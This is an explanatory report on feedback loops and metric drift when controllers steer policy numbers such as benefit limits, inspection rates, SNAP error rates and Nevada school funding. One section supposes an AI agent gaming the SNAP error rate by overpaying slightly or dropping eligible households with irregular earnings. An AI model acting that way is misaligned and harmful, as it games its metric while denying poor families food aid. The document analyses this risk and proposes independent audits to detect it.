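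The theorem concerns a mixture that randomly picks one of the rules the algorithm used over $T$ rounds each time a rule is needed. Farina and Perdomo proved that, on average, no single rule would have fitted the resulting data better than the mixture by more than the algorithm's total regret divided by $T$. For a no-regret algorithm, that margin shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows.

The proof needs no assumption about how people respond. A no-regret method has to work even against an opponent who sees each rule before choosing the data, and people who read a rule and react to it are no harder to handle than that opponent.

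A stable mixture for a benefit could mean drawing an income limit of 1,900, 1,950 or 2,000 at random for each applicant. Of two households with incomes of 1,960, one could then get the benefit and the other be refused it on the same day. If the authority drew one limit a month for everyone, it would treat the two households alike. Both could still gain and lose the benefit from month to month, because the theorem makes the mixture stable but not the limit drawn from it.

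Each round also changes a rule that people live under. With a general convex loss, one whose graph is bowl-shaped, the standard guarantee requires a hundred times as many rounds to cut the remaining error to a tenth. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) presents a later method that needs only a fixed number of extra rounds for each tenfold cut, and that number is roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

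They also showed that the lottery is unnecessary if people's responses are smooth and $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is at most one. The authority can then replace the mixture that this method finds with its average, a single limit that is also stable. This guarantee does not apply when claimants respond abruptly or too strongly.

### A stable rule can still be a bad one

The no-regret theorem compares rules on the same data, so it leaves out the different data that people would have produced under another rule. Farina and Perdomo cite earlier work describing worst cases where the stable solution has the highest loss of any rule once people's responses are counted.

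Even the lowest loss doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because the loss measures only prediction error. Suppose a job centre predicts that 20 per cent of a group will find work, so it spends nothing on training them, and 20 per cent find work. If it had predicted 60 per cent, it would have paid for training, and 60 per cent would have found work. Both predictions are stable. The average squared error is 0.16 for the first and 0.24 for the second, because individual outcomes are easier to predict when the employment rate is near 0 or 100 per cent. A controller that minimised this error would choose the first prediction and leave 80 per cent of the group out of work.

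The job centre's records would never reveal the mistake, because none of the people they list from the group received training. Rodemann, Fischer Abaigar and colleagues (2026) found more generally that the more a model affects the data, the less it can learn from them. They illustrated this trade-off with German records on job training for unemployed people.

### The Lucas critique

Economists met this problem in the 1970s, when governments evaluated policies with large statistical models estimated from past data. In 1976, Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that such models could not show what a new policy would do. Their equations describe how people behaved given what they expected from the old policy. A new policy changes those expectations, which changes the equations.

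Lucas argued that a model's good forecasting record does not show that it can predict the effects of a policy change. Forecasters kept adjusting their equations to recent errors, which kept short-term forecasts accurate while the underlying relations drifted. A controller that refits every month can look reliable for the same reason, even if its estimate of what a large change would do is worthless.

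Lucas worked through a numerical example of a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. Existing studies assumed that companies treated any credit as permanent. But companies that know the credit comes and goes rush to buy while it lasts. Assuming a 14 per cent annual cost of capital and equipment that loses 15 per cent of its value a year, Lucas calculated that switching on a frequent but short-lived credit has about seven times the effect of introducing a permanent one. If the credit is off for five years on average and then on for one, the effect is still about 4.5 times as large. These figures assume that companies adjust fully within a year, and Lucas expected a more realistic lag to lower the 4.5 figure somewhat.

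Such an error could destabilise a controller. Suppose an agent estimates the credit's effect from years when the credit rarely changed, and aims to correct half of the observed error with each adjustment. Once companies expect the agent's frequent changes, that estimate would be wrong. The real correction strength could be 4.5 times the intended 0.5, or 2.25, which is above the stability limit of 2 even with up-to-date data.

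Lucas ends his discussion of the tax credit by saying that economists can assess rules that are stable and well understood. This leaves room for policy that responds to events. By this argument, a published formula is safer than an agent that keeps revising how it sets the number, because people can learn the formula and researchers can measure how they respond to it.

### Earnings that stop just below the limit

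The clearest measurements of how people respond to a policy parameter come from earnings limits. When a benefit falls abruptly above a limit, many people earn just below it, which economists call bunching.

Ruh and Staubli (2018), in *Financial Incentives and Earnings of Disability Insurance Recipients*, studied monthly Austrian records. In 2012, people on disability benefits could earn 439 euros a month without losing anything. Earning one euro more cost the average recipient about 125 euros, a tenth of their after-tax income, through social security contributions and lower benefits. Recipients' earnings clustered sharply just below the limit. Ruh and Staubli estimate that the people in this cluster would have earned 196 euros a month more without the limit. Almost 60 per cent of those who kept their earnings just below the limit after joining the programme were still doing so five years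 later.

An agent that treated these records as fixed would misjudge the effect of any change to the limit. Suppose 1,000 recipients earn 430 euros, and an agent lowers the limit to 400 to save money. In the old data, all 1,000 earn more than the new limit, so the agent predicts a large saving. But many of them will cut their hours to keep the full benefit, so the government will save less than predicted and less work will get done.

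Ruh and Staubli expect that raising the limit would get more current recipients working, but would probably increase government spending overall because more people would claim. Records of people already on the programme would not include those extra claimants.

People may also respond to a rule that no longer applies to them, or that never existed. The US Social Security Earnings Test reduces some working pensioners' current benefits gradually as their earnings rise above a limit. Gelber, Jones and Sacks (2016), in *Earnings Adjustment Frictions*, found that people's earnings stayed bunched at the limit after the test stopped applying to them. Gelber, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Misperceptions of Nonlinear Budget Sets*, found that an unexpectedly large number of people stay below the limit, as if crossing it would cost them a lump sum. If an agent moved such a limit every month, people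 would respond to a mixture of its current value, its past values and mistaken beliefs about it.

Two parameters can also interact. British carers lose their entire Carer's Allowance if they earn a penny over the limit, which is 204 pounds a week after tax and certain other deductions. Until April 2025 this limit was not linked to the minimum wage, so carers close to it had to cut their hours every time the minimum wage rose, according to Centre for Care's *Welfare rights advisers navigating the welfare benefits system* (2026).

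The link has not removed the incentive to stay under the limit. The charity Contact reported in *Carer's Allowance earnings rules stop 2/3 parents working* (2026) that 36 per cent of the 815 parent carers in an online poll said they had turned down extra hours or pay because of the limit. Parents hurt by the limit may have been more likely to respond, so the Austrian earnings records are stronger evidence than this poll.

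### Applicants with AI assistance

Many benefits and public services depend on some eligible people not applying. Forms are long, rules are confusing, and people don't always know what they can claim. AI systems lower these barriers, which helps people get what the law already entitles them to but also changes how many people apply under a given rule.

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for surges in 12 countries and found 84 possible cases in 11 of them. Some German social courts, for example, largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55 per cent rise in cases in 2025, and some letters to these courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. Of the 84 cases, 90 per cent involved longer or more complex submissions, and 60 per cent involved a greater number of submissions. The paper uses "agentic" broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots.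 In almost all cases, a chatbot or similar tool wrote the text and a person did the rest.

Schmitz and colleagues started from 2,288 candidate services. To enter the dataset, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make applying easier, evidence of changed demand, and a named source that blamed AI. Fewer than one in twenty services met all three conditions. Government officials blamed AI in 58 cases, and only outside sources such as news outlets did in the other 26. The search may have missed services whose officials never noticed AI use or never mentioned it in public.

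Officials blaming AI for an increase is weaker evidence than a measured effect. Only 25 cases have yearly figures, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Schmitz and colleagues make no claim about how much AI contributed, but they argue that a different explanation would require many independent officials to have made the same mistake. The officials may not have reached their conclusions independently, though, because by 2025 AI was an obvious explanation for any rise in paperwork. The dataset makes it likely that AI is adding to demand for some services, but it doesn't show by how much.

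Even a moderate effect could lead a controller that steers spending to make the wrong adjustment. Schmitz and colleagues note that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases benefit budgets on past take-up, the share of eligible people who claim. If 60 per cent of eligible households claim a benefit and AI assistance raises that to 75 per cent, spending rises by a quarter without any change in need. A controller with a fixed spending target would respond by lowering the income limit. Households just above the new limit would lose the benefit because other eligible households had started claiming it.

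Faster responses to rule changes can also make a controller unstable. Suppose that raising an income limit makes 12,000 more households eligible, and that in the past 3,000 of them would have applied within three months. If AI assistants detect the change and help 9,000 to apply in that time, each adjustment has three times its former effect on spending in that quarter. For a controller that receives data one quarter late and is set to correct 40 per cent of the spending gap with each adjustment, the actual correction strength becomes three times 0.4, or 1.2, which exceeds the stability limit of 1 for that delay. The controller's estimate of how people respond is out of date before the next figures arrive.

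The surges in the dataset don't yet look like this. Schmitz and colleagues found no sign of agents navigating government websites by themselves, and the strain on services has so far been moderate. In 14 of the 84 cases, governments had already made applying harder, for instance by blocking some internet addresses from a public consultation in Japan. Fees, in-person appointments and limits on applications are quick to introduce, but tend to deter poorer people and those less comfortable with technology. If they stop applying, they disappear from the application data, and a controller could treat their absence as a fall in need.

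## How does the number being steered lose its meaning?

Metric drift is a growing gap between the number being steered and the purpose people chose it to represent. One example is treating a fall in applications as a fall in need.

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, described this problem in 1975 when writing about Britain's attempts to control its money supply. The Bank had estimated from past data how the public's demand for money responded to interest rates, but the relationship broke down when the Bank began to rely on it. Goodhart's law is the general claim that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when an authority uses it for control. Lucas made a similar argument about economic models.

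Campbell's law holds that the more weight a quantitative indicator carries in decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the work it is meant to monitor. The American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed it when writing about the evaluation of social programmes. One of his examples was President Nixon's crackdown on crime, during which police recorded offences as less serious ones.

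The number can stop reflecting what it is meant to measure in two ways, which need different remedies. An institution may collect data only where it acts, so its choices affect the number even if nobody tries to influence it. Or people who are judged by the number may change how they produce it.

### Inspections that create their own evidence

In the earlier examples, the labour inspectorate took its breach rate from a random sample of building sites. Suppose it drops the sample to save money and steers by the number of serious breaches its inspectors record. With 20,000 sites, an inspection rate of 10 per cent and breaches at 8 per cent of sites, they record 160 a year. If the inspection rate rises to 12 per cent, they record 192, even if no site has become more dangerous. A controller that treats the higher count as a sign of greater danger will raise the inspection rate again, so the feedback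 loop amplifies errors instead of correcting them.

The same thing can happen when the number of inspections is fixed and the controller only decides where they take place. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this for police patrols with an urn of coloured balls. For building inspections, the urn would hold one ball for each breach on record, red for district A and black for district B. Each day an inspector draws a ball at random, puts it back and visits the district of that colour. If the inspector finds a breach, they add another ball of the same colour.

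If both districts have the same breach rate, the inspectorate should split its visits equally, but drawing from the urn doesn't move the visits towards that split. The long-run share of visits to each district is random, and its probability distribution depends only on how many balls of each colour were in the urn at the start. With one of each, every split from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. If chance favours district A early on, A gets more visits, which produce more records from A.

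Ensign and colleagues proved that if the breach rate is 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, the share of visits going to B eventually approaches 100 per cent. A fair allocation, in proportion to breaches, would give B 52.4 per cent. The drift is slow when the rates are this close. With ten balls of each colour at the start, and ignoring luck, B's share is still only about 65 per cent after 15,000 recorded breaches. For years, chance in the first few visits could affect the allocation more than the real difference between the districts does.

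Complaints from workers and neighbours help, because they arrive whether or not an inspector visits. Let $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ be the breach rates, and give inspectors' findings a weight of $w_d$ and complaints a weight of $w_r$, adding up to one. If complaints reflect the true rates, the long-run share of visits to B, called $x$, satisfies

$$x=\frac{\lambda_B\,(w_d\,x+w_r)}{\lambda_B\,(w_d\,x+w_r)+\lambda_A\,\big(w_d(1-x)+w_r\big)}$$

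With equal weights and the same breach rates, $x$ is 53.6 per cent, only slightly above the correct 52.4. So a moderate flow of independent reports removes most of the distortion in this model. This result depends on complaints being accurate, and Ensign and colleagues point out that crime reporting varies by area and type of offence. Workers who fear losing their jobs may not report unsafe scaffolding.

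Their correction discounts breaches that inspectors found because the system had sent them there. Suppose 900 of 1,000 visits go to district A and 100 to district B, and both have a breach rate of 10 per cent. Inspectors record 90 breaches in A and 10 in B. The inspectorate then discards 90 per cent of the records from A and 10 per cent of those from B, which leaves nine from each. Survey statisticians do much the same when they give less weight to people who were more likely to be in the sample.

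Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on drug crime data from Oakland, California. In one comparison of two areas, the first should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols. The uncorrected urn moved towards sending every patrol there, while the corrected one settled near the right share. They also applied the correction to the inputs of PredPol, a commercial policing program. PredPol's allocations varied wildly between simulated years without the correction; with it, they still fluctuated, but around the right share. Officers in these simulations always discovered crime at its true rate, so the results demonstrate the feedback under favourable assumptions and don't measure its size in a real city.

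### Paying for information

Discounting cannot correct for a district that inspectors have stopped visiting, because there are no records from it to reweight. The remedy is exploration, which means inspecting some places to gain information, even if the inspectorate expects to find fewer breaches there. The simplest way is to choose some sites at random.

Exploring with random visits means finding fewer breaches. If targeted visits find a breach 20 per cent of the time and random visits 8 per cent, an inspectorate that targets all of its 2,000 visits a year finds 400 breaches. If it makes 200 of those visits at random, it finds 376, or 6 per cent fewer.

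But 200 random visits a year give an imprecise estimate. Spread over four quarters, they provide 50 visits each, and the standard error of a quarterly breach rate near 8 per cent is 3.8 percentage points. That is larger than the three-point error the controller is trying to correct. With 1,000 random visits a year, the quarterly standard error falls to 1.7 points, but the inspectorate then finds only 280 breaches. Alternatively, it could keep the smaller sample and adjust the inspection rate once a year.

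Better sampling can reduce this loss. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2023) uses American tax audit data to test a method that varies each return's chance of an audit with its predicted risk. The method kept an unbiased estimate of misreporting across all taxpayers while recovering about as much money as the methods it was compared with.

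In 2020, Greece used a system called Eva to choose which travellers to test for the coronavirus. Eva used exploration on a national scale, running at all 40 points of entry from August to November. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues describe it in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*. Travellers filled in a form at least a day before arrival. Eva grouped them by country and sometimes by region, estimated each group's infection rate every day, and discarded results more than 16 days old.

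Only about two travellers in a thousand were infected, so a group with few recent tests could look safe by chance. Eva therefore gave each group a risk score that rose with both its estimated infection rate and the uncertainty of that estimate. A group with a moderate but very uncertain rate could get tests ahead of one with a rate known more precisely. Without these exploratory tests, a sudden outbreak in a rarely tested group could have gone unnoticed.

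Laboratories took 24 to 48 hours to return results, which created another delay problem. Eva handled it by updating its uncertainty as if the pending results had already arrived and matched its expectations. Otherwise, it would have kept testing a group to resolve uncertainty that those results were about to resolve. The inspectorate in the delay example had no such safeguard against acting repeatedly on old data.

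In August and September, when Greece could test less than a fifth of arrivals, Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have found. In October there were fewer arrivals and a larger share of them got a test, so the ratio fell to 1.36. In the peak season, Eva also found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as testing based on published national figures for cases, deaths or positive results would have found. The system's designers calculated these estimates without a comparison group of airports that tested at random. The calculation gives extra weight to results from travellers who were unlikely to get a test, so it relies on Eva having tested some of them.

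People kept control of the larger decisions. Health officials set the number of tests available at each point of entry, and within that limit Eva chose whom to test without anyone approving each choice. Eva also flagged countries whose travellers looked risky. The Greek coronavirus taskforce and the prime minister's office then decided whether everyone travelling from those countries needed a negative test before arrival. They could reject a recommendation or weigh other factors, and Bastani and colleagues struggled to get them to state a fixed cut-off. Travellers from ten countries faced this requirement over the summer.

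Requiring a negative test before travel cut arrivals from a country by about 39 per cent. It also changed what Eva's infection rate measured. Because travellers from that country had already tested negative, the rate among them would fall even if the outbreak at home was getting worse. A controller that lifted restrictions whenever the measured rate fell could lift the test requirement just because the requirement had lowered the rate. Officials who know why the rate fell can avoid that mistake.

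### How American states lowered their error rates

Eva's travellers had little opportunity to change the test results. But in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), America's main food assistance programme, states help to produce the number the federal government judges them by, their payment error rate. States decide who is eligible and how much each household gets, and until now the federal government has paid for all the benefits.

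Each year a state draws a random sample of households on the programme, and its reviewers recheck their income, size and expenses. Federal reviewers then recheck some of those cases. If $B_i$ is the benefit paid to household $i$ and $e_i$ the counted error, the rate is

$$R=\frac{\sum_i e_i}{\sum_i B_i}$$

The counted error is the difference between the benefit paid and the correct amount, whether the payment was too high or too low. For eligible households, differences up to a tolerance (58 dollars a month in fiscal 2026) count as zero. Payments to ineligible households count in full.

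From 2004 the federal government paid bonuses to states with low or much improved error rates and fined some states with high ones. In 2015 the US Department of Agriculture's Office of Inspector General reported that all eight states it examined had used private consultants, review committees or both to reduce the errors their reviewers had found, instead of preventing errors. In California, some counties had hired a consultant but the state had not.

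A typical method was to examine a case more closely only after a reviewer had found an error in it. In one case, a household had received 164 dollars too much. The consultant suggested averaging its child support income over a longer period than usual and asking about child-care costs that the household had never reported. The recorded error fell to 84 dollars. Examining every case this closely would sometimes uncover new errors, but doing so only for error cases, with the aim of clearing them, lowers the recorded error rate.

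In the seven states that hired consultants, reported error rates fell by an average of 55 per cent between the year before and the year after. Wisconsin's fell from 7.38 to 1.11 per cent. The federal agency in charge of SNAP objected that the auditors had not documented other possible causes. The auditors replied that they had found no evidence that better training or computer systems explained such sudden falls.

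The agency's objection has some merit. Where auditors could use records to trace the effect of individual techniques, the reductions were smaller, such as from 3.86 to 3.45 per cent in one state (a fall of 11 per cent) and from 2.23 to 1.89 per cent in another (a fall of 15 per cent). But only two states supplied notes on the techniques, and the notes were incomplete. The audit is strong evidence that states biased their reviews, but weaker evidence that this bias caused the whole drop.

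The national SNAP payment error rate had reached a record low of 3.2 per cent in fiscal 2013. The federal government had raised the threshold for counting an error from 25 to 50 dollars in 2012, so fewer errors counted. USDA later reviewed all 53 state and territorial agencies and could not validate the data from 42 of them, according to its *SNAP Payment Error Rates*. It published no national error rate for 2015. Agri-Pulse's *States fiddle with SNAP error rates to win bonuses from USDA* reported that the department also withheld 31 million dollars in bonuses during an investigation.

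### Much higher stakes from 2027

The budget law of July 2025 made the same number far more important. From fiscal 2028, which starts in October 2027, states must pay a share of benefits that depends on their error rate (Corinth, 2026, *Paying for Payment Errors*).

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to below 8% | 5% |
| 8% to below 10% | 10% |
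| 10% or more | 15% |

For California, 15 per cent of benefits at 2025 levels would be 1.9 billion dollars a year. A state's share normally depends on its error rate three years earlier, so the fiscal 2027 rate determines the fiscal 2030 share. For the first year, states can choose between their 2025 and 2026 rates. States with rates above about 13.33 per cent in 2025 or 2026 get a temporary exemption.

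Congress may delay state payments until fiscal 2030. Leaders of the House and Senate agriculture committees unveiled a farm bill with that delay on 6 December 2026, according to Higham (2026), in *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal*, but it has not yet become law. If the three-year lag stays the same, the first rates to count would be those for fiscal 2027, which has already begun.

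The argument for the rule is that states have too little reason to get benefits right when they pay none of them. The national error rate was 10.62 per cent in fiscal 2025, compared with an average of 6.6 per cent from 2017 to 2019, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *SNAP's New Cost Share Requirement Is a Blunt but Necessary Tool* (2026). Grocery Dive reported that the department described the 2025 errors as more than 10 billion dollars of waste. But the rate counts underpayments as well as overpayments, so some of that sum is money that poor households should have received but didn't.

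### What a controller would learn to do

Suppose a state let an AI agent control its verification rules and income estimates, and told it to minimise the payment error rate. Better accuracy would lower the rate, but Corinth's analysis shows that other changes would also lower it because of how it is calculated.

One way to lower the error rate is to overpay slightly, because an overpayment within the tolerance increases total benefits without adding to the errors. Suppose a state pays a million households 300 dollars a month each. It pays 900,000 of them exactly the right amount, and errors in the other cases add up to 25 million dollars a month. Its error rate is 8.3 per cent, so it would owe 10 per cent of benefits, or 30 million a month. If it adds 50 dollars to each correct payment, total benefits rise to 345 million and the rate falls to 7.2 per cent. Ignoring the lag, the state would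 now owe 5 per cent, or about 17 million. It would save nearly 13 million a month, while the federal government's costs would rise by about 58 million.

States may not assign wrong amounts on purpose, as Corinth notes. A controller could produce the same result without any official intending it, for instance by learning to pick the lower of two plausible income estimates. Among larger mistakes, an overpayment also raises the error rate less than an underpayment of the same size. If a household should receive 300 dollars, overpaying it by 100 gives an error rate of 25 per cent, while underpaying it by 100 gives 50 per cent.

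The formula also gives the state a reason to exclude some eligible households. Enrolling a household lowers the state's error rate only if the household's expected error, as a share of its benefit, is below the current rate. A pensioner with a fixed income would usually meet that condition, but a family with irregular shifts and changing childcare costs might not. Suppose that 100,000 of the state's households have irregular earnings, and that errors average 20 per cent of their benefits. A wrongful refusal never counts as a payment error, so if the state drops all these households, its error rate falls from 8.3 to 7.0 per cent. Dropping them saves more than eliminating the overpayments would, and 100,000 eligible households lose their food assistance.

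Corinth suggests dividing the errors by the benefits households should have received instead of those they did receive. That would remove the reward for small overpayments, but the state could still lower its rate by dropping households with irregular earnings.

The temporary exemption rewards states for high error rates. Hawaii cut its rate from 20.94 per cent in 2023 to 6.68 per cent in 2024. The Cato Institute (2026) cites a complaint by one of Hawaii's senators that this progress exposed the state to more than 30 million dollars in potential costs, which it could have avoided by keeping its rate high. A controller that minimised the state's costs instead of its error rate might have kept the rate high.

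### Have states started dropping people?

The number of households on SNAP fell by 9.9 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, while unemployment rose slightly. Arizona's caseload halved. If the new rule caused the decline, caseloads should have fallen most in the states with the most to gain from a lower error rate.

Corinth grouped states by their 2024 rates. Caseloads fell by an average of 10.3 per cent in states with rates between 6 and 13.33 per cent, which had the strongest incentive. They fell by 7.0 per cent in states below that range and 7.2 per cent in states above it. Without Arizona, the first figure is 9.0 per cent. The differences were not statistically significant.

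This comparison cannot detect a response that all states shared, and every state had some reason to prepare for higher costs. The same law extended work requirements and restricted eligibility for some refugees. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Must Delay SNAP Cost Shift to Stanch SNAP Participation Losses* (2026) argues that the losses far exceed official forecasts. Those losing benefits include many children, older people and people with disabilities, whom the law's eligibility restrictions did not ostensibly target. That is consistent with states making enrolment harder, but it doesn't show whether the payment rule or the other changes caused the losses. The formula gives states an incentive to exclude households, but it is still unclear whether they have acted on it.

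### Chasing noise three years late

Sampling error would make this number hard to steer even for an honest controller. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026) point out in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* that a state's annual error rate has an average standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, while the middle bands are only two points wide. Illinois reported 9.91 per cent in 2023. If that were its true rate, a fresh sample would put it in the 10 per cent band about half the time and in the 15 per cent band almost as often.

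They conclude that luck matters more than administration in year-to-year changes, so good work may go unrewarded. Corinth's figures suggest that the rates are more stable than this conclusion implies. A state's 2024 rate explains 76 per cent of the variation in 2025 rates, and about half of states moved by less than one point. Both findings can be true because a small change can move a state into another band. Forty-three states fell into at least two bands between 2022 and 2025.

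An older penalty system, still in force, allows for this noise by penalising a state only if the lower end of its confidence interval is above 105 per cent of the national rate for two years in a row. The new cost shares do not take the interval into account.

Delay makes the noise harder to interpret. The department published the 2025 rates in June 2026, almost nine months after that fiscal year ended, and the resulting costs come even later. If a controller adjusted once a year and relied only on bills that were three years late, the stability condition for delayed data would limit its correction strength to about 0.45. The controller would also have to distinguish a real improvement from a lucky sample before its next adjustment.

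### Tests for metric drift

The most direct test is a random audit by someone with no stake in the result. The inspector general recommended that the federal government consider taking over SNAP's error reviews or giving them to an outside body, provided the benefits justified the cost. A National Academy panel had recommended a federal takeover in 1987. Auditors should give every case the same scrutiny, whether or not the first reviewer found an error. If they recheck cases the state has already reviewed, they can compare the two results without sampling error favoring either one, since both come from the same cases.

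For SNAP, the audit would also have to include people the state refused or removed, because even a perfect review of current recipients would miss the 100,000 households in the example above. An inspectorate likewise needs to make some random visits to sites that its controller classifies as safe. The gap between the audited and reported rates then measures the drift, and a widening gap is a reason to stop adjusting.

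Another test uses a second metric that the controller never optimises. For SNAP, it could be the share of eligible households that receive benefits. If the error rate and that share both fall, the state may be excluding people instead of improving accuracy. An agency that steers by the debts it recovers could track how many of those debts turn out to be wrong. The second metric has to stay out of the controller's reward and staff bonuses, or it becomes another target. It also shouldn't come from the same records as the first, since a biased review would distort both.

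Direct checks of outcomes are slower but harder to manipulate. Surveyors can ask poor households whether they had enough to eat, and hospitals can count injuries from building sites. Many other things affect these results, so they are unreliable guides for monthly adjustments. Over a year or two, though, they can show that the number being steered no longer reflects the outcome it is meant to measure. If recorded breaches halve but hospitals still treat as many builders for falls, the inspectorate should examine how it finds and records breaches before it changes the inspection rate again.

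## What happened when a school funding formula was updated often?

Nevada adjusts its schools' budgets in two ways. Once a year, a machine-learning score identifies pupils at risk of not graduating, and their schools receive extra money for them. Every quarter, an enrolment count of all pupils changes the schools' basic funding. The state's 2026 school budget crisis came from the enrolment counts, not the machine-learning score.

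Nevada is a useful case because it shows what happens to schools when new data keep changing their budgets. However, neither mechanism involves an AI agent, and no software adjusts the funding weights to reach a target.

### A graduation score for every pupil

Until 2023, Nevada counted pupils as at risk if they qualified for free or reduced-price school meals. That measure had become very broad, partly because federal rules let whole schools offer free meals once enough of their pupils qualify. In 2022–23 the state counted 271,618 pupils as at risk and set aside $66.9 million for them, or about $246 each. *A State Uses AI to Determine School Funding* (Lieberman, 2024) reports that state officials argued a school can't provide any real service for that sum.

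The replacement came from Infinite Campus, a company whose software Nevada's schools already used to record grades and attendance. Its model gives each pupil a score that predicts how likely they are to graduate on time, based on about 70 pieces of information, including test scores, behaviour, household size and how often parents log in to check grades. The score runs from 50 to 150 and can change daily, but Nevada checks it only once a year, around 1 October. Pupils in the lowest-scoring fifth of the state count as at risk, which in the first year meant a score of 72 or less.

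The state gives schools an extra 0.35 of the statewide base amount for each of these pupils, unless the pupil already qualifies for extra money as an English learner or through special education. In fiscal 2025 the base was $9,414, so the weight was worth $3,294 per pupil. The state uses the previous October's count so that districts can set their budgets before the school year starts. One charter school leader told the state's school funding commission that only three of his 800 pupils had qualified, and that all three had already graduated.

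In 2023–24, the first year of the new measure, the number of funded pupils fell to about 63,000. The total budget for them tripled to $197.8 million, so funding per pupil rose almost thirteenfold, to about $3,140. Some schools still lost much of their at-risk funding. At Mater Academy of Nevada, a group of charter schools where almost all pupils are poor, learning English or both, the number of pupils counted as at-risk fell from roughly 1,700 to 45, and at-risk funding fell from about $470,000 to $141,000.

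### A steady total and a changing group

Nevada's education department commissioned WestEd, a research organisation, to analyse the score. *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025) compares the pupils who qualified in 2022/23 with those who qualified a year later. It makes the same comparison for direct certification, which identifies pupils whose families already receive certain public assistance. The percentages are shares of the pupils who qualified in the first year.

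| | Graduation score | Direct certification |
|---|---|---|
| Left the group | 47% | 28% |
| Left because the measure changed for them | 27% | 12% |
| Entered the group | 43% | 24% |
| Entered because the measure changed for them | 30% | 9% |
| Net change | −3.6% | −4.0% |

The other pupils who left or entered had mostly moved into or out of Nevada's public schools. Some had started or stopped qualifying for special education or English learner funding.

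The small net change is little evidence of whether the score is stable, because the cutoff fixes the size of the group. If every pupil's score rose by five points, the cutoff would too, and the same pupils would qualify. The statewide total can change only if there is a change in the number of pupils or in how many of them bring in money under another heading.

Score changes removed 16,984 pupils from the group, and changes in direct certification would have removed slightly more, 17,443. The percentage removed would have been lower under direct certification because it covers more than twice as many pupils. So part of the turnover comes from funding a small group with a sharp boundary, and any narrow measure would have some of the same problem. The percentage is still what matters to a school that pays a tutor out of this money.

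The change in at-risk pupils varied widely between districts. Clark County, which includes Las Vegas and has most of the state's at-risk pupils, lost 49 of its 53,670. That was largely luck, because score changes added 3,529 pupils while moves and changes of category removed 3,578. In Washoe County, which includes Reno, both effects reduced the count. It lost 1,833 of its 5,057 at-risk pupils, or 36 per cent, and its at-risk money fell from 15.4 to 10.4 million dollars. Under direct certification, its count would have fallen by 7 per cent.

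Washoe's pupils may have left the at-risk group because they became more likely to graduate. They could also have left because pupils elsewhere did worse, since the cutoff is a statewide rank, or because the model changed, since Infinite Campus retrains it about once a year. In 2024 the company was considering removing race and gender from the inputs. Nevada's model classed 46 per cent of Black pupils as at risk, compared with 9 per cent of white pupils, so the company's decision could move millions of dollars between schools without any legislator voting on it.

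### Does a school lose money when its pupils improve?

Educate Nevada Now, which advocates for more school funding, objects to the score in *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* because pupils who start to do well with extra help lose the money that paid for it. It cites the nearly 17,000 pupils whose scores took them out of the at-risk category in one year.

Those 17,000 are poor evidence for the objection. The counts are from October 2022 and October 2023, and schools first received money based on the score in the 2023–24 school year. By the second count, they had been receiving it for about three months at most, too little time to improve many pupils' chances of graduating. Some of the movement is probably due to chance, because a pupil just below the cutoff one year can easily be just above it the next.

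The objection is more convincing as a warning about incentives. An earlier Nevada grant also paid schools for struggling pupils and stopped when results improved. One principal recalled parents asking why the school shouldn't "just let it slide a year and get funding back". A school that expects to lose its tutor when results improve has less reason to build a programme around one, though few teachers would hold back pupils' progress for money.

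Tanner and colleagues argue for the score because it picks out poor pupils who are also struggling at school, while a poverty measure treats all poor pupils as equally in need of help. Of the pupils it identified, 96 per cent qualified for free or cheaper meals, so most of the money still goes to poorer families. On the state English test, 60 per cent of them scored at the lowest level, compared with 26 per cent of other pupils. This comparison is partly circular, because test results are among the model's inputs.

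Their argument also depends on the predictions being accurate, as they acknowledge. Lieberman reported that Infinite Campus puts their accuracy at roughly 95 per cent. But about 19 per cent of Nevada's pupils don't graduate on time, so predicting that every pupil will graduate on time would be right about 81 per cent of the time. The company expects its predictions to be less reliable for a nine-year-old than for a fourteen-year-old with a long school record. Even a perfect forecast of who will drop out wouldn't identify which pupils would benefit most from extra money, or how much they need.

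Targeting fewer pupils leaves more money for each of them. WestEd's figures imply that about 147,000 pupils would qualify under direct certification, while Educate Nevada Now expects 90,000 to 100,000. If the state divided the same $200 million among them, each pupil would receive about $1,400 under WestEd's estimate or $2,100 under Educate Nevada Now's, instead of $3,294. Educate Nevada Now wants the state to increase the total over time.

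A gradual scale would reduce the turnover while keeping the score. Under the present rule, a pupil whose score rises from 71 to 73 costs the school 3,294 dollars. If that amount instead shrank steadily from its full value at a score of 62 to zero at 82, the same rise would cost the school 329 dollars. David Knight, an education finance researcher at the University of Washington, suggested this kind of taper in an interview with Lieberman. New America's *When Students Get Lost in the Algorithm* (2024) also proposed a sliding scale. It also objected that the model's inputs are public but their weights are not, so outsiders can't check how the model reaches a score.

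In the 2025 funding law, legislators delayed any new method of identifying at-risk pupils until at least the 2026–27 school year, according to the Nevada Department of Education's *2025 Session Board Impacts* (2025). The state's school funding commission then scheduled a discussion of the at-risk model for May 2026.

### The enrolment crisis of 2026

The basic grant, which is paid for every pupil, is updated more often than the at-risk weight. Districts write their budgets in spring using enrolment forecasts. Once school starts, the state recalculates their funding every quarter from actual enrolment. If fewer pupils enrol than forecast, the district loses funding after it has hired its teachers.

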